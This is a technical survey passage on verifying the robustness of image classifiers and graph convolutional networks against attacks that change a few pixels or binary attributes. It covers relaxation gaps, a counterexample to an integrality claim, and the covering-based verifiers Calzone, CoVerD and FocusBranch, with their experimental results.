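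A top-t certificate therefore cannot exist if the network misclassifies some image in the hull, even if it is robust on the ball. Better slopes do not help, because the induction holds for any valid slopes. Splitting ReLUs does not help either if the verifier treats each split as an extra linear constraint on the hull. Every image in the hull belongs to at least one case, so proving all the cases would prove that the network is robust on the whole hull. Tighter ReLU relaxations that are valid on the hull have the same limit, because they can only reduce the ReLU gap.

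A certificate therefore proves more than the budget requires. With a budget of five on an MNIST image, it also guarantees that the label stays the same if 50 pixels each move by a tenth of the distance to either end of their range. A network may resist every five-pixel change and still fail this stronger test. An attack that searches the hull could reveal such cases. If it finds a misclassified image there, tuning the slopes further cannot produce a certificate, and the verifier should instead split the problem by which pixels may change.

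### Splitting by pixel

Network B can be solved by splitting the problem into two cases, one for each pixel that may change. If only $x_1$ may change, then $x_2 = 0$ and the three pre-activations are $x_1$, $-x_1$ and $1 - x_1$. None of them changes sign, so every neuron is stable and the LP gives exactly 1. The same holds if only $x_2$ may change. The true minimum is the smaller of the two minima, which is 1.

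For larger budgets, the verifier can fix the pixels gradually. Deng and colleagues describe each subproblem by a set $S$ of pixels and a level $l$, and allow at most $t - l$ changed pixels outside $S$. The maximum of a linear function over such a subproblem still has a closed form. The verifier takes the $l$ pixels in $S$ with the largest possible contributions, then the $t - l$ largest among all remaining pixels. Their example has eight pixels, a budget of four, $S = \{1, 3, 7, 8\}$ and $l = 2$. The four largest contributions overall come from pixels 2, 4, 5 and 6, which are all outside $S$, where only two changes are allowed. The verifier instead selects pixels 1 and 7 from $S$ and then pixels 2 and 4, which gives a lower maximum.

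If $S$ contains exactly $l$ pixels, all of them may change freely, and at most $t - l$ of the other pixels may change. The convex hull of the subproblem is then a box for the pixels in $S$ combined with the hull of a smaller ℓ0-ball for the rest, so only the remaining $t - l$ changes can be split fractionally among pixels. At $l = t$, no other pixel may change, so the input set is an ordinary box and the cardinality gap is zero. If $S$ contains more than $l$ pixels, fractional choices within $S$ are still possible. For example, in network B, the set $\{1, 2\}$ with $l = 1$ is the entire original problem.

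The number of subproblems grows quickly with the level. For an MNIST image there are 784 sets with one pixel and 306,936 with two. A proof at a low level saves the most work, because it covers every larger set that includes the same pixels. Deng and colleagues can drop a set once they have proved any of its subsets with one fewer pixel. By their account, Bunel and colleagues also add non-zero entries one at a time, but in a fixed order, and they hold every skipped entry at zero. This keeps the subproblems from overlapping and can tighten their bounds slightly, but each subproblem then has only one parent whose proof can eliminate it.

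A verifier can also use pixel splits to improve the hidden bounds without splitting the final problem. In the four-neuron extension of network B, bounding $F$ separately for each pixel shows that it is always 1 on the ball. Adding $\hat z_4 = ½$ to the LP then makes the fourth neuron stable and forces $F = 1$ and $z_4 = ½$, so the LP gives the exact minimum margin of 0.5. The induction does not rule this out, because the new bound comes from examining the pixels one at a time and does not hold on the hull.

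## Relaxing both constraints at once: graph networks with binary attributes

In a graph of scientific papers, each node is a paper and each edge is a citation. A paper's attributes are zeros and ones that record which words of a fixed vocabulary it contains. An attacker can only add or remove whole words, so it is natural to limit the number of changes. In *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) certified classifiers for such data with a linear program that relaxes both the ReLUs and the limit on changes. Network B from the previous section is a counterexample to their claim that the second relaxation adds no error.

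### Classifying a node from its neighbours

A graph convolutional network (GCN) predicts the class of a node, such as a paper's topic, from its own attributes and those of nearby nodes. Each layer first averages every node's values with its neighbours' and then applies the same weights to all nodes:

$$\hat Z^{(i+1)} = A\, Z^{(i)} W^{(i)} + b^{(i)}, \qquad Z^{(i)} = \max(0, \hat Z^{(i)}).$$

Row $n$ of $Z^{(i)}$ contains the values of node $n$, and $Z^{(1)} = X$ contains the attributes. The entry $A_{mn}$ is the weight that node $m$ gives to node $n$. It is zero unless the nodes are linked or $m = n$, in which case it equals $1/\sqrt{d_m d_n}$ in a standard GCN, where $d_n$ is the number of neighbours of node $n$, counting $n$ itself.

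The attacker cannot change the edges, so $A$ is constant and the GCN is an ordinary ReLU network whose inputs are the attributes. With one hidden layer, a node's scores depend only on nodes at most two edges away, so the verifier can ignore the rest of the graph. But the attacker can still change a paper's predicted topic by editing a different paper. Zügner and Günnemann therefore allow at most $q$ attribute changes at any one node (the local budget) and at most $Q$ in total (the global budget).

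### Fractional attributes

The linear program replaces each unstable ReLU with its triangle relaxation. It also lets each attribute take any value between 0 and 1, and limits the sum of the absolute changes to $q$ for each node and $Q$ overall. Each attribute starts at 0 or 1, so its absolute change is the fraction $\delta$ from the previous section. With a single budget, the relaxed input set is the convex hull of the allowed binary inputs.

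With both budgets, the relaxed set is still the convex hull, by the same argument about extreme points. The only new case is a node that has a fractional attribute and has used its whole local budget $q$. Since $q$ is a whole number, the node must have a second fractional attribute, and we can shift a small amount of change between the two in either direction without affecting the local or global total.

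### Bounds on the hidden neurons

In the first hidden layer, each pre-activation is a linear function of the attributes. Changing attribute $d$ of node $n$ from 0 to 1 adds $A_{mn}W_{dj}$ to neuron $j$ at node $m$, and changing it from 1 to 0 subtracts the same amount. For the upper bound, the verifier lists the possible increases, keeps the $q$ largest for each node, and adds the $Q$ largest of those to the original pre-activation. The lower bound uses the decreases in the same way. Zügner and Günnemann prove that both bounds are exact.

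For example, take two linked papers with three attributes each, so that every entry of $A$ is ½. If the papers' attributes are $(0,1,0)$ and $(1,0,0)$, a hidden neuron with weights $(2, -3, 1)$ and no bias has pre-activation $-0.5$ at the first paper. Flipping the first paper's three attributes raises this by 1, 1.5 and 0.5 respectively. In the second paper, only flipping the third attribute raises it, by 0.5.

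| Budgets | Increase | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| $q = 1$, $Q = 2$ | 1.5 + 0.5 | 1.5 |
| $q = 2$, $Q = 2$ | 1.5 + 1 | 2 |
| No limit | 1 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 | 3 |

For later hidden layers, Zügner and Günnemann use interval arithmetic, which does not account for how the neurons share the budgets. This does not affect their experiments, because all the networks have one hidden layer.

### The dual certificate

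The dual of the linear program is a backward pass like that of Wong and Kolter, except that values also travel back along the edges of the graph. It produces a number $\hat\nu_{nd}$ for each attribute, and

$$\Delta_{nd} = [\hat\nu_{nd}]_+\,(1 - X_{nd}) + [\hat\nu_{nd}]_-\,X_{nd}$$

is the amount by which changing that attribute lowers the linear estimate of the margin. Each budget has its own multiplier in the dual. Zügner and Günnemann derive the best values of these multipliers in closed form, and substituting them gives the bound

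$$J = -\sum_i \mathbf{1}^\top \nu^{(i+1)} b^{(i)} \;-\; \sum_{n,d} X_{nd}\,\hat\nu_{nd} \;+\; \sum_{\text{unstable}} l\,[\nu]_+ \;-\; \sum_{(n,d)\in T} \Delta_{nd}.$$

The set $T$ contains the $Q$ largest values of $\Delta$ among the $q$ largest for each node. This last sum replaces the box term $\varepsilon\|\hat\nu^{(1)}\|_1$ in Wong and Kolter's bound.

If $J$ is positive for every rival class, the node is certified robust. With the lower slopes fixed at $\alpha = u/(u-l)$, computing these bounds takes about as long as running the network once per class. Fixing the slopes instead of tuning them reduced the largest certifiable $Q$ by an average of 0.54 on the Cora-ML dataset, 0.18 on Citeseer and 2.3 on PubMed. Zügner and Günnemann call the difference negligible, but that description is less convincing for PubMed, where the largest certifiable $Q$ averaged only 5.82 with fixed slopes and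 normal training.

The verifier also uses the set $T$ to construct an attack. It changes the attributes in $T$ that have a positive $\Delta$ and runs the real network on the result. If the network predicts another class, the node is certified non-robust. If neither test succeeds, the node remains undecided.

### The claim of a whole-number solution

Zügner and Günnemann state in Corollary 4.5 that the relaxed program is integral with respect to the attributes, meaning that at least one optimal solution has only whole-number attributes. They use this to prove Theorem 4.2, which says that once the ReLUs are relaxed, also allowing fractional attributes does not lower the minimum margin. They conclude that the linear program handles binary data exactly.

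Network B disproves both statements. It fits their model as a single-node graph with $A = 1$. The node has two attributes, both originally 0, and $q = Q = 1$. As before, the correct class has the score $F$ and the rival has the constant score 0.5. The lowest $F$ under the triangle relaxation is $|x_1 - x_2| + 1 - x_1 - x_2$. This equals 1 at each of the three allowed binary inputs, which gives a margin of 0.5, and equals 0 only at (½, ½). The program's minimum margin is therefore $-0.5$, which no binary attributes attain.

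The proof fixes the slopes at their optimal values. The dual bound is then the minimum of one linear function of the attributes, and changing the attributes in $T$ attains that minimum. This part is correct, but the proof then concludes that the same attributes solve the relaxed program. That does not follow, because the linear function is only a lower bound on the relaxed margin, and at these attributes the margin may be higher than the function's value.

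For network B, any two equal slopes are optimal, and the linear lower bound on $F$ is then $1 - x_1 - x_2$.

| Attributes | Linear lower bound on $F$ | Lowest $F$ in the relaxed program |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (½, ½) | 0 | 0 |

The linear function reaches its minimum at two allowed inputs and everywhere on the segment between them, but the relaxed program reaches the same value only at the segment's midpoint. In general, the lowest relaxed margin for given attributes is the largest of the linear bounds over all choices of slopes. A maximum of linear functions is convex, so its minimum can lie away from the corners of the set.

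A weaker statement survives. For any fixed slopes, including the best ones, the dual bound is the same for binary and fractional attributes, and some allowed whole-number attributes minimise the linear function. The theorem becomes an inequality. If $m_{\text{bin}}$ is the minimum margin with binary attributes and relaxed ReLUs, then

$$J \;\le\; m_{LP} \;\le\; m_{\text{bin}} \;\le\; m_0,$$

where $m_{LP}$ is the minimum of the full relaxed program and $m_0$ is the true minimum. In network B the middle inequality is strict, with $-0.5$ on the left and 0.5 on the right.

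The robustness certificates remain valid, because this chain relies only on duality and on each relaxation enlarging the set of allowed values. The non-robustness certificates are also valid, since each comes from running the real network on an allowed input. However, fractional attributes, as well as the triangle relaxations of the ReLUs, can now cause a proof to fail.

The claim can still hold for individual nodes. Zügner and Günnemann compared the dual bound with the value at the attributes selected by the dual solution, and the two were equal for most nodes when the slopes were tuned. For each of those nodes, a whole-number choice of attributes solves the relaxed program.

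### Robust, non-robust and undecided nodes

The experiments used three standard datasets of scientific papers: Cora-ML with 2,995 nodes and 2,879 attributes per node, Citeseer with 3,312 nodes and 3,703 attributes, and PubMed with 19,717 nodes and 500 attributes. Each network had one hidden layer of 32 neurons and learned from labels for 10% of the nodes. The local budget $q$ was 1% of the number of attributes, which is about 29 for Cora-ML, 37 for Citeseer and 5 for PubMed. At the main global budget of $Q = 12$, the local budget therefore restricts the attacker only on PubMed.

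Robust training added a penalty to the ordinary loss whenever the bound $J$ fell below a target of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ for labelled nodes or $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.4$ for unlabelled ones. For unlabelled nodes, the network's own prediction served as the label. The table gives the results at $Q = 12$ with fixed slopes. Zügner and Günnemann give only approximate non-robust shares for two datasets and none for PubMed, but they state that at most 30% of nodes were undecided at any budget on any dataset.

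| Dataset | Normal training: robust | Non-robust | Undecided | Robust training: robust | Not certified robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 54% | about 25% | about 21% | 91% | 9% |
| Citeseer | 17% | about 67% | about 16% | 76% | 24% |
| PubMed | 15% | at least 55% | at most 30% | 63% | 37% |

The last column includes both non-robust and undecided nodes, so it is an upper bound on the undecided share after robust training. Zügner and Günnemann write that an attack with $Q \le 12$ on the Citeseer model "cannot do any harm", but nearly a quarter of the model's nodes had no certificate.

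Robust training made the networks more robust, not just easier to certify. On Citeseer, the attack succeeded on all but about 33% of nodes before robust training, so at most that share could have been robust. Afterwards, 76% were certified robust. The robust share rose from at most 75% to at least 91% on Cora-ML, and from at most 45% to at least 63% on PubMed. Accuracy on unlabelled nodes stayed within one percentage point of normal training, but accuracy on PubMed's labelled nodes fell from 99% to 90%.

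Putting the bounds directly into the cross-entropy loss, as Wong and Kolter did, gave a slightly higher average for the largest certifiable $Q$ on all three datasets. But it certified fewer nodes at the training budget, for example 58% instead of 76% on Citeseer. When Zügner and Günnemann raised the training budget on Citeseer from 12 to 48, accuracy fell from 99% to 87% on labelled nodes and from 68% to 66% on unlabelled ones.

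A node's neighbourhood also affected its robustness. On Cora-ML, almost every node certifiable for $Q \ge 50$ had a two-hop neighbourhood in which the network assigned at least 80% of nodes to the same class. Nodes with a medium number of neighbours were the most robust. The attacker has more papers to edit when a node has many neighbours, and each neighbour has more influence when there are few.

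The undecided share reflects the cardinality gap and the ReLU gap together, but does not measure them exactly. Some undecided nodes may be non-robust nodes on which the attack failed, and others may be robust nodes that better slopes would have certified. Network B would count as undecided, because its bound is $-0.5$ and the attack finds only inputs with a margin of 0.5. The published shares do not show how many real nodes resemble it.

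*Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024; published in *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery* in 2026) proposes an improved certificate for GCNs that classify nodes whose attributes may change. It encloses the values the network can produce in polyhedra.

### Changes with unequal costs

An attacker may find it easier to add a word to a paper than to remove one. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) extends existing graph certificates to attacks in which insertions and deletions have different weights. Choosing the most harmful changes is then a knapsack problem, in which each change has a value and a weight, and the total weight is limited both at each node and across the graph.

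When changes use different amounts of the budget, picking the largest values no longer works, and fractional changes can lower the margin more than whole ones, even for a linear function. Suppose the budget is 4, deleting one word uses 3 and lowers the margin by 5, and adding each of two other words uses 2 and lowers the margin by 3. The best whole-number attack adds both words and lowers the margin by 6. A fractional attack deletes the one word, uses the remaining 1 on half an addition, and lowers the margin by 6.5. The fractional set is therefore larger than the convex hull of the allowed inputs, which adds a loss that does not occur when all changes use the same amount.

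Schuchardt and colleagues offer two ways to compute the worst case. When each change uses one of only two possible amounts of the budget, dynamic programming gives the exact answer. For each node, it records the greatest harm from every number of insertions and deletions that fits within the budget. It then combines the nodes one by one, keeping the greatest total harm for each amount of the budget used so far. The running time grows quickly with the budget, but they argue that small budgets are enough because graph networks are usually brittle. The faster alternative allows fractional changes and chooses them by the ratio of harm to budget used, first within each node and then across all nodes. It can overstate the harm, as in the example, so the certificate stays valid but may be weaker.

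### Newer verifiers with other limits

Several recent graph verifiers do not limit the number of attribute changes. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026), for example, limits the size of each change to a node's features. Zügner and Günnemann point out that for binary attributes, a size limit below 1 allows no change.

*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) presents GNNev, an exact verifier that gives each attribute its own interval and applies global and local count budgets only to edges. It starts with the last layer alone and adds earlier layers only if the proof fails, which keeps most problems small. When at most two edges could be deleted, it settled every tested node within 40 seconds on Cora and 120 seconds on CiteSeer.

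GNNev represents each possible edge change by a 0-or-1 variable and limits the sum of these variables. The same constraint on attributes would give the exact minimum margin for Zügner and Günnemann's problem, which would show which of their undecided nodes are robust. Computing this margin might be slow, since a neighbourhood of only ten papers in Cora-ML has 28,790 attributes. Liu and colleagues report that GNNev's complexity already grows quickly with the number of edges that the attacker may change.

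## Experiments on attacks that change a few pixels

Exact verifiers exist for few-pixel attacks on image classifiers, so researchers can count how many robust images a relaxation fails to certify. These counts show that a single bound for the whole ℓ0-ball often fails to certify robust images even when the attacker may change only one pixel. The more successful verifiers split the ball by which pixels may change and try to use as few pieces as possible.

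### One bound for the whole ℓ0-ball

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen added the top-t bound to GPUPoly, a verifier that runs linear bound propagation on a GPU. They tested it against attacks that can change one pixel, using the first 100 test images for each of eight networks. They used Calzone, an exact verifier for few-pixel attacks, to find the true number of robust images.

| Network | Correctly classified | Robust | Certified by top-t |
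|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected 6 × 200, adversarial training | 99 | 97 | 94 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 98 | 95 | 36 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall, adversarial training | 94 | 93 | 57 |
| MNIST, ConvMed, adversarial training | 99 | 94 | 43 |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 97 | 94 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ConvSmall, adversarial training | 83 | 75 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ConvMed, adversarial training | 86 | 83 | 0 |
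| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall, adversarial training | 70 | 61 | 0 |

Since the top-t bound is exact for every linear function on the ball, the failures must come from how the verifier handles the network's nonlinear parts. Its triangle relaxations may be too loose, or its slopes may be poor, since GPUPoly sets them by a fixed rule. The cardinality gap may also contribute.

We can't tell from the counts which of these happened, because the verifier computes one final bound for each image and all three problems lower it. Solving the linear program over the hull would show how much the fixed slopes lower the bound, and an attack on the hull could reveal images for which the cardinality gap alone rules out a certificate. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen report neither test. Network size is not the whole explanation, because the adversarially trained ConvSmall architecture had 57 certified images on MNIST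 and none on Fashion-MNIST.

### Why smaller pixel sets help

Suppose the verifier lets only the pixels in some set $S$ change. To bound a first-layer neuron, it then adds the $t$ largest contributions from $S$ instead of from the whole image. This can narrow the neuron's range a lot in a convolutional network, where each first-layer neuron depends on a small window of pixels. If the window is 5 × 5 and $S$ contains 40 random pixels of an MNIST image, only about 1.3 of them fall inside the window on average, so an attacker with a budget of five can usually change at most two of the neuron's inputs. The narrower ranges make more neurons stable and shrink the triangles of the others, which reduces the ReLU gap.

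The hull also shrinks, because the attacker can spread a fractional budget over only the pixels in $S$. If $S$ has exactly $t$ pixels, the allowed inputs form a box, so the cardinality gap disappears.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen measured how often such proofs succeed. They took three networks with one image each, drew 500 random pixel sets of each size up to 200, and tried to prove robustness for budgets from one to six. On the same sets, they compared the top-t bound with bounds over the box and over the scaled polytope, which enforces the budget but allows pixel values outside their range.

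The top-t bound's success rate was never lower than the box's and was often higher, especially for small budgets or large sets. This is expected because the box lets every pixel in $S$ change at once, which exaggerates the attack most when $S$ is much larger than $t$. The polytope did significantly worse than top-t for every budget above one, and worse than even the box for budgets of five and six. The top-t bound took about as long to compute as the box bound.

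### Covering every set of t pixels

A proof for a set $S$ rules out every attack that changes only pixels in $S$. To cover the whole ℓ0-ball, a verifier therefore needs a covering design, which is a collection of sets, called blocks, such that any $t$ pixels lie together in at least one block.

Take an image with seven pixels and a budget of two. There are 21 pairs of pixels, but these seven blocks contain all of them:

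$$\{1,2,3\},\ \{3,4,5\},\ \{1,5,7\},\ \{2,5,6\},\ \{3,6,7\},\ \{1,4,6\},\ \{2,4,7\}.$$

Each block contains three pairs and no pair occurs twice, so no smaller collection of three-pixel blocks could cover every pair. If the verifier proves six blocks and fails on $\{1,2,3\}$, it can check the pairs $\{1,2\}$, $\{1,3\}$ and $\{2,3\}$ separately, for a total of ten problems instead of 21.

The reduction is much greater for a real image. A block of 50 pixels contains about 2.1 million of the $2.4 \times 10^{12}$ sets of five pixels in an MNIST image, so a covering by blocks of 50 needs at least 1.15 million blocks. Larger blocks would lower this number, but the verifier would fail on more of them.

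### Calzone and CoVerD

Calzone, published in 2023, was the first verifier built on this idea. It starts from a covering of the image and runs GPUPoly on each block's box, where all the pixels in the block can change. If a proof fails, it covers that block with smaller blocks and tries again. Once a failed block has only $t$ pixels, Calzone passes it to a mixed-integer solver, which either proves the case or finds a counterexample.

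The best block sizes depend on the network and the image, so Calzone first samples 400 random sets of pixels of each size up to 99 and records how often GPUPoly succeeds and how long it takes. It then uses dynamic programming to choose the sequence of block sizes with the lowest expected total time.

Calzone's main weakness was its starting coverings. Finding the smallest covering is unsolved for most sizes, and Calzone relied on general constructions. According to *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, its coverings of MNIST images were on average four times as large as the best general lower bound for a budget of four, and 8.4 times as large for a budget of five. With a budget of five, Calzone often failed to finish within five hours.

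The same paper introduces CoVerD, which uses a different kind of starting covering. The seven blocks above come from projective geometry, which produces very small coverings but only for particular numbers of points, not including 784. CoVerD takes a geometry with more points than the image has pixels, picks random points to stand for the pixels, and deletes all other points from the blocks. Any $t$ pixels still share a block, because their points shared one before the deletion. The number of blocks stays the same, but their sizes now vary.

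For an image with four pixels, one could keep the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 of the example. The seven blocks become

$$\{1,2,3\},\ \{3,4\},\ \{1\},\ \{2\},\ \{3\},\ \{1,4\},\ \{2,4\}.$$

Keeping the points 4, 5, 6 and 7 instead gives six pairs and one empty block. The average block size is 12/7 in both cases, and the variance is 24/49. The paper proves that these two numbers never depend on which points are kept. If the geometry has $v'$ points in blocks of $k'$, and the image has $v$ pixels, then

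$$\mu = \frac{v k'}{v'}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \mu\left(1 + \frac{(v-1)(k'-1)}{v'-1} - \mu\right) \le \mu.$$

One geometry that CoVerD used for a budget of five pixels has 1,508,598 points and the same number of blocks, each containing 88,741 points. For an MNIST image, the formulas give blocks of 46 pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 6.6. A covering by equal blocks of 46 pixels would need at least 1.78 million blocks. Unequal sizes allow fewer blocks because the number of five-pixel sets in a block grows roughly with the fifth power of its size, so the extra sets in the large blocks outnumber those missing from the small ones.

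The original blocks would take up 124 gigabytes, so CoVerD generates them one at a time and deletes the surplus points immediately. It also has to choose among many possible geometries without building any of them. It assumes that the block sizes follow a bell curve with the mean and variance above, and predicts the total running time as

$$T = \sum_k N_k\,\big(\tau_k + (1-p_k)\,R_k\big).$$

Here $N_k$ is the expected number of blocks with $k$ pixels, $\tau_k$ is the time to bound one of them, $p_k$ is the sampled success rate, and $R_k$ is the expected time to split and settle a block that failed. CoVerD picks the geometry with the lowest $T$. On robust images, it was on average 2.8 times faster than Calzone for a budget of four and 5.1 times faster for a budget of five. It also verified some images within 42 minutes for a budget of six, which Calzone had not attempted.

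### Top-t bounds inside each block

CoVerD still runs GPUPoly on a box, so a proof for a block of 46 pixels must hold even if all 46 change. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen replaced the box with the ℓ0-ball inside the block, in which at most $t$ of the 46 pixels change. Verification then succeeds on more of the large blocks, and the planner can start from larger ones.

They compared the two versions at the largest budget that CoVerD had attempted on each network. They repeated each run with three random seeds, using eight GPUs and a limit of five hours per image. The top-t version was between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast on robust images, depending on the network, with a geometric mean of 3.16. The next table gives the times for the third image in the MNIST test set.

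| MNIST network | Budget | CoVerD, minutes | CoVerD with top-t, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected 6 × 200, adversarial training | 4 | 206–212 | 44–56 |
| ConvSmall | 5 | over 300 | 72–73 |
| ConvSmall, adversarial training | 6 | over 300 | 155–194 |
| ConvMed, adversarial training | 5 | 111–112 | 59–60 |
| ConvBig | 3 | 250–252 | 216–218 |

The average speed-up probably understates the improvement, because it leaves out images that CoVerD failed to finish in all three runs. There were six such cases on the MNIST networks, and the top-t version settled all of them within the time limit. The top-t version was sometimes slower than CoVerD on images that both settled quickly. With one seed, it took 20.7 minutes to find a counterexample that CoVerD found in 2.2 minutes.

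On ConvBig, a single top-t bound for the whole image certified nothing, even for one changed pixel. Applying the same bound within blocks helped prove robustness to three changed pixels, but it saved little time on this image.

### Letting some changes fall outside the set

CoVerD needs a block for every set of $t$ pixels, because all the changed pixels must lie inside the block. Deng and colleagues relax this requirement in FocusBranch, whose subproblems allow up to $t-l$ changed pixels outside the focus set $S$, where $l$ is the level.

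An exchange argument shows why the closed-form maximum of a linear function over such a subproblem takes the best $l$ pixels of $S$ first. No contribution is negative, so some best attack changes exactly $t$ pixels, at least $l of them in $S$. Swapping one of these for a pixel in $S$ with a larger contribution never lowers the total, so we may assume that the attack includes the best $l$ pixels of $S$. Those pixels already satisfy the condition on $S$, so the attacker can choose the other $t - l$ pixels from anywhere in the image.

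If a bound is too low to prove a subproblem, FocusBranch splits it. When the focus set has more pixels than the level $l$, FocusBranch can replace it with smaller sets at the same level. For example, at level 2 it can replace $\{1,3,7,8\}$ with $\{1,3,7\}$, $\{1,3,8\}$ and $\{3,7,8\}$, which together contain all six pairs of pixels from the original set. When the focus set has exactly $l$ pixels, FocusBranch adds one pixel and raises the level by one. In an image with eight pixels, it splits $\{1,3\}$ at level 2 into six sets at level 3, one for each remaining pixel. FocusBranch cannot split a set of exactly $t$ pixels at level $t$, so it passes the set to the mixed-integer solver Gurobi.

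With a budget of five pixels on an MNIST image, proving the level 2 subproblem for one pair of pixels rules out attacks on all 79 million five-pixel sets that contain the pair. If the bound succeeded for every pair, about 307,000 bounds would prove the image robust, whereas the covering above uses 1.5 million blocks.

Low-level bounds also fail more often, because they leave more pixels free. FocusBranch therefore samples subproblems at every level, estimates their success rates and running times, and starts at the level with the shortest predicted total time. Level 0 is the single top-t bound for the whole ball. Starting at level $t$ is equivalent to running CoVerD with top-t bounds.

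### Results for budgets of three to six

Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks. Two were very hard to bound, so they tested those on only ten images each and only with a budget of three pixels. They tested the other eleven on 100 images each. There were 1,058 correctly classified cases, where a case is one image on one network.

They then removed every case in which the attack program σ-zero or one of the verifiers found an attack within the budget. The second column of the table gives the number of cases that remained.

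| Budget | No known attack | Verified by FocusBranch | Verified by CoVerD with top-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 940 | 940 | 940 |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 782 |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 375 |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 131 |

For a budget of five, the original CoVerD verified 100 cases, 99 on convolutional networks and one on a fully connected network. FocusBranch verified 274 cases on convolutional networks and 367 on fully connected ones, while CoVerD with top-t verified 196 and 179, respectively.

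The time limit put the older verifiers at a disadvantage. Every tool had 30 minutes per case on a machine with four GPUs, whereas the earlier experiments allowed five hours and used eight GPUs of an older type. CoVerD with top-t took more than an hour on some images in the earlier experiments, and a similar case would count as a failure here. The comparison shows which tool proves more in half an hour, but not which cases the older tools could settle with more time.

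Removing cases with known attacks also raises the success rate. For a budget of five, FocusBranch verified 87% of the remaining cases but only 61% of all correctly classified ones. Another 30% had known attacks, and 9% were undecided. For a budget of six, FocusBranch verified 35% of all correctly classified cases, 39% had known attacks and 26% were undecided.

The drop at six pixels occurs because an MNIST image has about 130 times as many sets of six pixels as sets of five. In every unverified case, FocusBranch either ran out of time or stopped early because it predicted a running time of more than twice the limit, so these cases may or may not be robust. The drop also varied greatly between networks. FocusBranch verified 55 of 62 cases on one convolutional MNIST network and 4 of 47 on a Fashion-MNIST network.

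Training also affected how many cases could be verified. Deng and colleagues trained five of the six fully connected networks to resist few-pixel attacks, using a method designed to make certification easier. One of the five was retrained from the sixth network, so the two have the same architecture. For a budget of five, FocusBranch verified 61 of 70 cases on the retrained network and 47 of 68 on the original.

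On the two hardest networks, with a budget of three pixels, the two tools verified similar numbers of cases. On an MNIST network with 34,688 neurons, where each tool had an hour per case, FocusBranch verified 8 of 9 cases and CoVerD with top-t verified 7. On the only CIFAR-10 network, FocusBranch verified 4 of 5 cases and CoVerD verified 3. CoVerD's CIFAR-10 count comes from published times on different hardware, because Deng and colleagues could not run CoVerD with the same settings on their machine.

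The experiments exclude auto_LiRPA, an older tool with its own ℓ0 bound, because it certified some images for which an attack was known. The underlying method is sound, but the code produced these false certificates because it is written for input values between 0 and 1, and some of the tested networks use rescaled inputs.

### Where the improvement comes from

An ablation on the retrained network, with a budget of five, tested the two ways of splitting separately. The full method verified 61 of 70 cases. Restricted versions verified 49 when they always started at level 0, where they can only split by adding pixels, and 56 when they always started at level 5, where they can only split by shrinking the focus set.

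The last figure is surprisingly high, because a search that starts at level 5 follows essentially the same plan as CoVerD with top-t, which verified only 31 of these cases. Most of the improvement on this network therefore came from something other than the lower levels, most likely batching. FocusBranch bounds hundreds or thousands of subproblems together on the GPU, while CoVerD bounds them one at a time on each GPU.

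A second experiment supports this explanation for convolutional networks, but not for fully connected networks in general. Deng and colleagues ran both tools on a single GPU without batching or other parallelism, mostly with budgets of five and six.

| Networks | Verified by FocusBranch | Verified by CoVerD with top-t | Speed-up where both succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 292 | 197 | 5.5 times |
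| Convolutional | 140 | 155 | 1.1 times |

Without batching, FocusBranch kept a large advantage on fully connected networks but verified slightly fewer cases than CoVerD with top-t on convolutional networks. With batching and all four GPUs, it was 11.5 times as fast on the same convolutional networks and budgets, so that speed-up came mainly from parallel work.

The starting levels differed in the same way. For a budget of five, FocusBranch started below level 5 in 290 of the 367 proofs on fully connected networks, but in one of the 274 on convolutional networks. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the small windows of convolutional neurons. A subproblem below level $t$ allows at least one change anywhere in the image, and the bound for each neuron assumes that this change hits the most harmful pixel in its window. If the neuron depends on only a few pixels, one such change can account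 for much of its range. At level $t$, all the changes must stay in the focus set, and most windows contain few pixels from that set.

Small differences between the tools may be due to chance. When Deng and colleagues repeated the single-GPU run on the retrained network with a budget of five, FocusBranch verified 18 cases instead of 15 and CoVerD with top-t verified 12 instead of 18, which reversed their ranking. Both planners choose block sizes using measured running times, so small timing errors can change their choices. A later version of FocusBranch fits smooth curves to the samples and chose the same plan in every repeated test.

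### Exact solving with and without splitting

Deng and colleagues also gave Gurobi the exact verification task as a single problem, with 0-or-1 variables for both the pixels and the unstable neurons. On the fully connected networks, Gurobi verified 1,245 of the 1,817 cases with budgets from three to six, taking 58.7 seconds on average for the cases it solved. FocusBranch verified 1,599, with an average of 44.6 seconds. Gurobi verified none of the convolutional cases.

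Solving the exact problem with Gurobi worked better on the small networks than the problem's worst-case difficulty would suggest. The published counts for CoVerD with top-t on the same 1,817 cases add up to 1,235, slightly fewer than for Gurobi alone. These networks have at most 1,536 neurons, and most were trained in ways that make certification easier, so Gurobi may have had few neuron variables.

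The exact solver has a much smaller role in FocusBranch. Of the 2,799 cases that FocusBranch verified across all networks and budgets, only 206 needed Gurobi. In the other 93%, splitting by pixels tightened the linear bounds enough to finish the proof, even though FocusBranch uses fixed slopes and never splits a ReLU. The share of proofs that used Gurobi fell from 8.4% for a budget of five to 2.7% for a budget of six, possibly because cases with many unresolved pixel sets ran out of time.

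The remaining solver calls are small problems in which only $t$ pixels can change. Deng and colleagues tried replacing Gurobi with α,β-CROWN, the GPU verifier that won the 2025 competition, on their smallest network with $t = 3$, but it was ten times slower on average.
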